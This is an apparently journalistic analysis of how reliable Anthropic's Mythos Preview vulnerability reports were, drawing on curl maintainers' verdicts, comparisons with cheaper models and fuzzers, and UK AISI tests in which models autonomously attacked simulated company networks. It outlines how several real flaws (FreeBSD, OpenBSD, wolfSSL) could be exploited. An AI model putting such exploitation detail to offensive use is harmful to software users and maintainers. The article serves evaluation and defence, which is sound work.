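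Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. The selection of reports is a bigger concern than the sample size. If Anthropic had drawn the 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie within about five percentage points of 89%, but the contractors saw reports that had already passed the model's own filter and that Anthropic had chosen to send. If they could also see Claude's rating before they gave their own, they may have leaned towards it.

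A larger check soon made Claude's severity ratings look much less reliable than they had in April. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and they confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic published both numbers and used the lower one to project that nearly 3,900 of its 6,202 candidates with such ratings would deserve them. The launch claim of "thousands" therefore still holds, provided that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

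The true-positive rate rose from 91.4% in September to 94.2% in November. If the totals are cumulative, the firms checked 4,476 findings between the May and November updates and confirmed 95.7% of them. VulnCheck found it odd that the rate rose while duplicates and withdrawn findings outnumbered fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary explains most of this, because it counts a finding as a true positive if a firm confirms that the bug is real, even when somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because the faulty code is hard to reach in practice, or because the bug lies outside the project's threat model, which is the set of attacks the project aims to resist. The rate can therefore rise while the findings become less useful. Anthropic also warns on its dashboard that a firm may have confirmed a false finding or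 rejected a real one.

The 94.2% figure does not describe the reports that maintainers receive. A firm had judged every report that went through it to be real. The other 63% had no outside check, and Anthropic gives no accuracy rate for them.

### Why maintainers rate flaws lower

In September Garrity checked Claude's severity ratings against the maintainers' on the ledger entries that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of these entries high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

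The comparison probably covers no more than a few hundred flaws, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory and few of the findings had one. It also favors Claude, because it leaves out most of the findings that maintainers dismissed altogether. Maintainers seldom publish an advisory for something they regard as an ordinary bug. Including those findings would probably widen the gap.

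Garrity suspects that Claude judges severity generically, and that a prompt written by a specialist might have done better. He could not check this because the ledger gives no scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method of rating a flaw. CVSS builds a score from set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the machine or help from a user. With those answers, outsiders could see where Claude and a maintainer disagree. Garrity had already asked for them in June.

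Some of the disagreement would remain even if Claude rated flaws perfectly by the contractors' standards. A contractor reproduces the bug and considers what an attacker might do with it. A maintainer also knows how people use the program, which inputs can reach the faulty code, and which risks the documentation leaves to the user. Their incentives also differ. Anthropic pays the contractors, while a maintainer who accepts a vulnerability has to write an advisory, work out which versions it affects and hurry out a release, and can avoid that work by calling it a bug. A maintainer's rating is therefore imperfect too, but it is the better guide to what a flaw means for users. Anthropic seems to agree, since its disclosure policy says that it generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree on severity.

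Duplicates are another problem. The ledger listed two in September and 1,654 in November. The glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, so the model had evidently found the same bugs repeatedly and Anthropic had failed to notice in time. VulnCheck misread the increase in duplicates as proof that other people were finding the flaws first while they sat in Anthropic's queue. Some of the extra work fell to maintainers. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. On 2 November, after it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, that total was 3,225. About a third of the unverified reports therefore seem to have been duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

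Withdrawn findings rose from 245 in September to 419 in November. It is hard to say how many of these were mistakes, because Anthropic withdraws a finding when it retracts it, when the bug turns out to be a known issue, or when an edit to the text gives the finding a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic also reported 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched, so those reports were accurate but of no use to the maintainers.

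### Fifty reports to curl

The fullest account from maintainers who receive such findings comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. It has more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars and games consoles, and few programs have had as much scrutiny. Stenberg has published his team's assessment of two batches of findings from Anthropic's models.

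In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered him access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, so someone who already had access ran the scan for him. The report he received on 6 May covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing because it was the model's own label. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with barely any false positives.

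The second batch was much larger. In late October another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, signed the project up for unchecked findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg opened a public GitHub issue for each of the 45, spreading the work over several days to spare his colleagues.

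Early press coverage used an incomplete count. Poireault wrote that Stenberg had analysed 34 of the reports, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck said the remaining nine were still awaiting assessment. When Stenberg published the verdict on all 45 reports on 18 November, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities had fallen to five.

| curl's verdict | May | November |
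|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |

One of the four reports in the bottom right-hand corner urged curl to replace correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

Yet 41 of the 45 November reports, or 91%, identified a real problem. That is close to the rate at which the outside firms confirm findings, which largely reconciles their figure with Stenberg's. Claude is usually right that something is wrong with the code but often wrong that the problem matters for security. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In this batch, 80% of the reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier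 in the year.

The 11% figure may not apply to other projects. Curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of these findings might have qualified a few months earlier. Anthropic's model had rated nearly all of them low, whereas the firms mostly check findings with high ratings. Curl also has few vulnerabilities left to find, which lowers the share of any tool's findings that are correct. For example, a scanner that raises ten false alarms per project will be right 90% of the time where it also finds 90 real flaws, but half the time where it finds ten.

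### Firefox, Cloudflare and OpenAI's scanner

Mozilla's experience with Firefox is the best evidence that the findings are accurate. Developers usually change their code only once they are convinced a flaw is real, so Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 count for more than a contractor's verdict. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of findings that Mozilla's engineers rejected, which would be useful to know.

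The earlier Firefox work allows a rough comparison with curl. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent Mozilla were real. Anthropic also says that 271 is over ten times the number of vulnerabilities Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, so that number was at most 27. If the two figures refer to the same work, Mozilla counted only about a quarter of the 112 bugs as vulnerabilities. That share was still larger than at curl, perhaps because a browser runs code from any website a user visits, which gives attackers many more ways to exploit a memory error.

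Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gave no figure for either. Companies like Cloudflare have an advantage over open-source volunteers here, because the engineers who run the model already know the code and can discard a bad finding in minutes.

Some findings have also been as serious as Anthropic said. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that browsers and other programs use to recognise genuine websites. A fake bank site, for example, could have looked legitimate. The flaw has a CVE number and a patch.

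Maintainers have published much less about the reports they get from OpenAI's and Google's models. For OpenAI, Stenberg's comments in May are the most useful. By then, curl had scanned its code with AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI (Codex Security). Over eight to ten months, the tools' findings led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg clearly valued the tools, but he gave no separate figures for OpenAI's and did not say how many findings his team had rejected. By late August, Codex Security had nothing left to report on curl, but AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days, according to its own researcher Stanislav Fort in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026).

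No maintainer seems to have published a count like Stenberg's for Google DeepMind's systems. The 72 fixes from CodeMender suggest that maintainers found those patches acceptable, but the total doesn't show how many others they rejected.

### Who pays for the checking?

Before 2026, the usual complaint about AI-written bug reports was that people had made them up with a chatbot. Stenberg examines one in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it identified as faulty did not exist, and the crash it described never happened. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, after a flood of made-up ones. The reports since then have mostly been competent. Anthropic likewise says that maintainers used to get mostly "slop" (worthless AI-generated material) and now get high-quality reports.

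Competent reports can take longer to assess than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but has to think hard about a correct description of odd behaviour before deciding whether an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg estimates that this work takes hours to days per issue. Even at two hours each, the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November would take about 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person. Stenberg also complains that AI reports are far too long, whatever the complexity of the bug, and says that people still write better ones.

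A Linux Foundation survey found that AI slop hits the largest open-source projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for this, because anybody with a chatbot can send a report, but the same maintainers also receive Anthropic's findings.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe outside reporters a prompt answer. He says they did when reports offered rare insight, but maintainers can now run a model themselves and get much the same list of possible vulnerabilities. The hard part is deciding which are real, and he thinks outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. If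 he is right, an unchecked report is worth little more to a maintainer than free use of the model.

Curl's work with AISLE fits his exception. AISLE's engineers spent about a year on curl, checked what their tools found and wrote several dozen changes to the code themselves. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg praised "detailed and accurate findings backed up by a team of skilled humans". *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft also sorted findings for maintainers, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in twenty became a report. Some of the rest may have been duplicates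 or trivial rather than false alarms, but somebody still had to go through them.

The evidence from curl is mixed on whether reports with ready-made patches lighten the load, as the title of that post suggests many people hope. Many of the November findings came with a proposed patch, and a few of these were almost exactly what curl needed. More often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix himself, and 11 of the bugs were still open after two weeks. According to Stenberg's slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, so a patch saves little of the work, most of which goes into finding out whether there is a vulnerability at all. A maintainer has to do that before he can judge the patch, and the report that had its problem backwards shows the risk of skipping this step.

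Stenberg doesn't regret joining OSS Scanner, because bug reports help improve curl, and he thinks other people with AI tools would have sent him most of these findings anyway. But he wrote that it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay as trivial as the first 45.

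## Do the new models find more than existing tools and cheaper models?

Anthropic's launch materials gave outsiders little with which to test Stenberg's remark that other people's AI tools would have found most of the same bugs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted in comments the institute republished that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with existing automated security tools and had given no false-positive rates. She added that the company had made its claims harder for experts to check by withholding the model even from independent evaluators. Anthropic has since published accuracy figures for the findings it had people check, but apparently no comparison with existing tools.

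The obvious tools to compare the models with are fuzzers, which run a program on random inputs, and static analysers, which examine source code without running it and flag patterns that look dangerous. Careful projects already use both, so a new model helps them only if it finds something these tools miss, or finds the same things with less effort. Effort matters because static analysers produce many false warnings and a developer has to review each one, as Adam Finney explains on the CHERI Alliance's website.

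It was also hard to tell how much of the work people had done. Anthropic said that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human steering, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defined "fully autonomously" to mean that nobody intervened after the initial request. That definition leaves out the work people did before and after the model's run. According to *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), on the security blog flyingpenguin, Carlini told Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the blog, that he had written the scaffold (the program that prompts the model and gives it tools) and built a FreeBSD environment for it. Contractors checked reports afterwards, and in some browser cases Anthropic's staff worked with the model to make an exploit more serious. Carlini and colleagues gave computing costs for their OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches but no staff hours, so nobody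 can compare the full cost with that of a human audit.

### What fuzzers and static analysers had missed

Anthropic did offer some indirect evidence about fuzzers. It said that automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the bug. The line causes a crash only if a single video frame has 65,536 slices, which random changes to ordinary video files are very unlikely to produce. A model that reads the code can instead notice that two sizes of number don't match. So a model can find bugs that fuzzers miss, but we can't tell from this example how many bugs fuzzers find that the model misses, or what each would find for the same money.

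Curl provides better evidence, because the project had used fuzzers and static analysers for years before it tried AI, and the AI tools still led to hundreds of bug fixes. Stenberg considers AI analysers significantly better than any traditional ones at finding security flaws. They can detect when code doesn't do what the comment beside it describes, check code written for platforms where curl can't run its other analysers, and find where code breaks the rules of a network protocol.

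The older tools may also have left fewer bugs for Mythos Preview to find. Its scan of curl found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which the resulting report attributed to heavy fuzzing, past audits and protective limits in the code. The model might find many more bugs in a less tested project, but a fuzzer might too.

In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer complained that the model's 244-page system card never mentions fuzzers or CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. He is right that Anthropic did not measure the model against either. The launch post does contrast the model with fuzzers, which had all missed the FFmpeg flaw, but one bug cannot replace a measured comparison.

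### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's older models

Anthropic's published comparisons are between its new model and its earlier ones. The best known is the Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two. Ottenheimer examined the fuller account in the system card. Anthropic started with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran Mythos Preview five times on each, or 250 times in all. The model succeeded in 181 runs, or 72.4%, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell to 4.4%. Schneier on Security gave the wrong impression when it described "181 usable attacks" on vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, because 181 was the number of successful runs, and Opus 4.6 had found the two bugs used in most of them.

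Ottenheimer concluded that, without those two bugs, Mythos Preview was statistically indistinguishable from the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. This understates the difference between the models, though it may hold for the remaining bugs, because Sonnet 4.6 also picked out the two bugs as promising but couldn't turn them into working exploits. An attacker needs only one working attack, so the gain was real, though much narrower than the figure of 181 suggests.

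The CyberGym benchmark has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model gets a general description of a known flaw and must reproduce it in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The writer Cal Newport called this solid incremental progress in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, though the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The score is weak evidence of how well a model can search unfamiliar code, because the model starts with a description of what to look for. The flaw may also have been in the model's training data, and Carlini and colleagues gave that risk as a reason for testing on undiscovered flaws instead.

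Anthropic also reported a test that has received less attention, on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters these programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 150 to 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all ten in fully patched software.

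This is the fairest of the comparisons because every model had the same code and the same number of tries, but their budgets differed. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6, so if the runs were of similar length, Opus could have had five tries for the price of one Mythos Preview try. Extra tries might have closed much of the gap in simple crashes, of which Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many. They would probably have helped less at tier 5, which neither older model ever reached.

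The closest comparison for finding flaws in a real product comes from Mozilla. A scan of Firefox with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and Mythos Preview later identified 271, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Opus found the 22 in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. The jump to 271 is impressive, particularly since some of the easier bugs had already been fixed after the Opus scan. But the figures don't show how much computing or staff time each search took, and everyone involved had more practice by the second one.

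Such comparisons can show that a developer's new model beats its old one in a set-up the developer chose. Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon was ten times better at fixes than an unnamed rival has the same limits. A defender who already runs fuzzers and a cheaper model with good prompts can't learn from these comparisons how much the new model would add.

### Eight cheaper models and one function

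The security company AISLE tried to answer part of that question within two days of the launch. It sells a system that finds and fixes flaws and can run on several companies' models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes how models that cost much less handled the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The main test used CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copies part of an incoming message into a 128-byte area of memory. A header fills the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96, but the only length check allows up to 400 bytes. An attacker can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take control of the machine.

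AISLE showed each model only the faulty function. It told the model that the code handled login data from the network and that the length came from the incoming packet, then asked for a security assessment in a single request, with no tools. All eight models found the overflow: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B and Mistral's Codestral 2508. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens (short chunks of text), compared with a list price of $25 to $125 for Mythos Preview.

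The cheaper models did less well at planning the attack. The full attack takes more than 1,000 bytes, far more than fits in the overflow. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across several requests to the server (six by Anthropic's account, 15 by Fort's). None of the cheaper models proposed this when Fort described the problem. Some suggested other solutions, such as a much shorter attack, which AISLE did not test.

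Their results also varied widely on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. OpenBSD's network code fails to check the start of a range of data that another computer reports receiving. An attacker can choose a starting number so far out of bounds that the arithmetic overflows, and the system treats the number as both below one limit and above another. The system then deletes the only entry in a list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole sequence and proposed essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 identified most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

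Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work and that the "moat", or lasting advantage, lies in the system around the model. Many sceptics cited his test, and some readers treated it as more evidence than it was. Newport presented it as two separate findings, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from Fort, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort's test. Ottenheimer wrote that all eight models were open-weight, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was not.

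Critics mainly replied that AISLE had done the hardest part itself. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also stressed how much context the models had received. Fort acknowledged in his original post that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and that prompts often included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". That hint points directly to the arithmetic behind the OpenBSD flaw.

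Another reader, Chase Brower, showed why preselecting the code matters. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the corrected code in 12 of 18. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw and a model flagged code at these rates, it would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones. AISLE's original test had excluded those other functions.

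The test also doesn't address Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had worried most about its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But this makes it harder to support the claim that the model helps defenders, because its clearest gain over cheaper models is in the skill that defenders need least often, as Fort pointed out. Exploits do have some defensive use. For example, Carlini and colleagues might have assumed that a standard protection would block an attack on the FreeBSD flaw, and they learned only by trying that it didn't apply there.

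### Searching the whole kernel

Fort's next test, in *System Over Model*, introduced nano-analyzer, a scanner that runs every file through the same steps instead of starting with a preselected function. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for bugs using that briefing and a few worked examples. It then reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence that the finding is wrong.

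AISLE ran this scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The kernel had about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and the scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed its own results. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest, with help from other coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for the file-sharing code confirmed one of them, a mistake that had been fixed elsewhere in 2017 after a static analyser flagged it. Another was a 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing when Fort wrote.

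This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown bugs in a large codebase, but weaker evidence about whether it would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Fort's detection rates for CVE-2026-4747 come from runs on the 1,653-line file that contained it, not from the kernel-wide scan. He argues that adding more files would not change the result because the scanner treats each file separately. That is true of detection, but in a full scan the flaw would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40 findings that somebody reviewed.

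Three models took part in both of AISLE's tests of this flaw:

| Model | Function alone: found flaw | Function alone: accepted fix | Scanner on whole file: found flaw | Scanner on whole file: accepted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b no longer raised false alarms about the fix, but it missed one detection. Each configuration was run only three times, so chance could explain much of the difference.

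Fort put the computing cost of both kernel scans (he also scanned OpenBSD's) and all the model tests at under $100, and contrasted it with a price in the tens of thousands for Anthropic's work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's figure of under $20,000 covered its whole search of OpenBSD, which found much else. The one run that found the showcased OpenBSD bug cost under $50, though Carlini and colleagues said that number makes sense only in hindsight. Anyone who tests a model on a flaw that has already been published has that hindsight.

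The security trainer clearbluejar got less favorable results in *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside rerun of AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files (some 20,000 lines) with two open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates and kept 30 after review, only one of which was a real bug. The 30 did not include CVE-2026-4747, because the model had reported a length check that the code didn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b detected CVE-2026-4747 but dropped it after rating it "uncertain" in two of three reviews.

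When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, so the first miss was bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b kept the flaw in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. An additional filter, which checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug, cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, but the post does not report whether the one real bug was among them. The original 30 did not include CVE-2026-4747, so clearbluejar supplied it separately, and the filter kept it five times out of five. Each step worked well on its own, but no single run went from the 50 files to a short list that included the flaw. Ottenheimer later wrote that clearbluejar had "recovered" the flaw, but did not mention the failed first runs.

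AISLE and clearbluejar both have something to sell. AISLE's business depends on customers believing that the system matters more than the model, and it has advertised itself as "Mythos" at home. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such pipelines. But Tenable, which had access to Mythos Preview, reached a similar view. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, Tenable's report, says that the best results in over 500 hours of testing came from combining the model with a purpose-built harness, detailed context and expert oversight. Tenable sells security products too, but its report still adds some support for this view.

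### Was the FreeBSD flaw already known?

*Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026) argues that the model recalled an old fix and discovered nothing. By Ottenheimer's account, the faulty code came from the University of Michigan, and MIT repaired its own copy in 2007. FreeBSD imported an unrepaired copy in 2008 and never applied the fix. The fix was public, so the model could have learned it in training.

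The old records support much of this. *MITKRB5-SA-2007-006* (MIT Kerberos Team, 2007) describes a function called svcauth_gss_validate, which copied outside data into a 128-byte buffer named "rpchdr" after poorly checking the data's length. *CVE-2007-3999* (MITRE, 2007), the official entry for that flaw, lists the affected software as MIT's Kerberos login system and some programs that use it. FreeBSD's function is called svc_rpc_gss_validate, and its buffer has the same name and size. In *rpcsec_gss* (2026), Mark Johnston, the developer who repaired FreeBSD's function, described the same mistake. The two pieces of code almost certainly share an origin, although these records don't show how the code reached FreeBSD.

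A near-identical bug had been public for 19 years, which weakens an argument in Anthropic's launch post. Carlini and colleagues wrote there that if a model finds a previously unknown bug, they can be certain the bug was not in its training data. But Ottenheimer hasn't shown that the model used the older bug. The mistake is simple enough that a competent reader could spot it without having seen the older version, and nobody has tested the model on a disguised copy of the code. AISLE's eight models may also have learned about the 2007 flaw, so their perfect score has the same problem. The OpenBSD flaw is probably a better test, and the cheap models gave conflicting answers on it.

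Even if the model recalled a known flaw, the finding was still useful, because the hole was real and nobody had closed it for 17 years. Ottenheimer is wrong to call the target an "old" operating system, since FreeBSD (2026) issued fixes on 26 March for versions that people were still using, including 14.4. But if the model did rely on recall, it should be compared with a much simpler tool that searches for copies of code with known flaws, which might also have found the hole.

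Ottenheimer had earlier accused Anthropic of crediting Mythos Preview with finding the flaw when Opus 4.6 had found it. His post on flyingpenguin cited FreeBSD's advisory, which predates the launch and credits Carlini "using Claude" without naming a model. He revised the accusation after Carlini wrote to say that he had used Mythos Preview. The dates are compatible with Carlini's account. Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), the ledger entry for the flaw, gives 19 March as the day it was reported to the maintainer. Anthropic committed to a hash of its report the next day, which shows that the text existed by then but not which model found the flaw.

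Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, while Mythos Preview needed none. The new model's advantage on this flaw was therefore that it saved an expert's time, and nobody has published how much time it saved.

### Was the announcement overblown?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with "sandboxing" turned off. A browser's sandbox confines a web page's code so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. His objection is correct for the Firefox test, which ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, but not for everything Anthropic reported. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their exploits for previously undiscovered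 flaws ran on fully hardened systems, and that one of them chained four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes. They withheld the details because the flaws had no patches yet, so in April outsiders could check the weaker Firefox demonstration better than these exploits.

Marcus also wrote that open-weight models could do a fair amount of what Mythos could "in a simplified preparation". He summarized AISLE's test more carefully than many others did, and the later scans have mostly supported his summary when it comes to finding flaws.

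His last reason was that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. The CyberGym scores are consistent with that. The ten complete takeovers in the OSS-Fuzz test are less consistent with it, as is the large increase in Firefox exploits, even though two bugs account for most of that increase. In a Hacker News comment, tptacek wrote that security researchers overwhelmingly expect frontier models to bring a very large number of serious vulnerabilities, and disagree only about whether Mythos is a true step change from its contemporaries.

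### What a fair test would need

To settle that argument, somebody would have to give every tool the same code, budget and human help. The tools should include a well-configured fuzzer and static analyser, a cheap model in a good scanner, an older frontier model and the new one. Some of the code should come from obscure projects and be checked for old flaws in related software, so that no model could rely on a published answer. The budget would have to cover computing and the staff time spent on set-up and checking. Each tool would need several runs, because Gemma missed once in 18 and a single run could have been that miss. Organisers would then rewrite all the findings in one format, hide which tool produced each, and ask maintainers to judge them. The most useful result would be the number of serious flaws that each tool found and the others missed.

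No study from 2026 seems to meet all these conditions. Cisco's comes closest in scale. According to Ottenheimer, Cisco, a Glasswing partner, ran six frontier models on 1.8 billion lines of code and found that the outcome did not depend on the model. His summary gives no budgets or results for individual models, and the comparison covers only frontier models, not fuzzers or the cheapest models. Ottenheimer also reports that Niels Provos, the engineer who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, reproduced Anthropic's finding with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Provos directed the models with his own software, which he also used to find new flaws. The new flaws are stronger evidence because he already knew about the OpenBSD bug.

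Public credits for finding flaws allow a rougher comparison. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April, and Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, counted three credited to AISLE and three to Anthropic. Both companies were seriously searching the same system. But three each is a very small sample, nobody knows what either company spent, and Anthropic was still reporting other FreeBSD flaws privately. AISLE's system has also used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the equal count doesn't show that a cheap model can match Anthropic's.

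The same security team at curl assessed every tool's findings, which makes the results easier to compare. After the first Mythos Preview scan, Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, and he called the excitement "primarily marketing". He added that the easier bugs were still there when the earlier tools ran, and that the model might do much better on other code. The order of the scans could matter a great deal, and nobody can say which tool would have found the most without running them all on the same version of curl.

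## What have independent evaluators tested?

Some outsiders can run controlled tests on the models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its published results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models measure their ability to carry out attacks. Academic and company researchers have tested models on some defensive tasks, such as patching flaws and investigating break-ins, but apparently without access to Mythos Preview.

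### Mythos Preview in a simulated company network

Heidy Khlaaf complained after the launch that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview even from independent evaluators, but AISI did get to test it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI sorts these tasks by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the hardest level, "expert". Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

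Each of these tasks tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine many. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called ranges, for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

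AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while the model was still making progress, so a bigger budget would probably have raised its score. But the task was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

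### OpenAI's model three weeks later

On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's launch, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), took this as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. A later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and doesn't explain the difference.

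By then Anthropic had given AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But both developers had a model that could do something no model had done before April.

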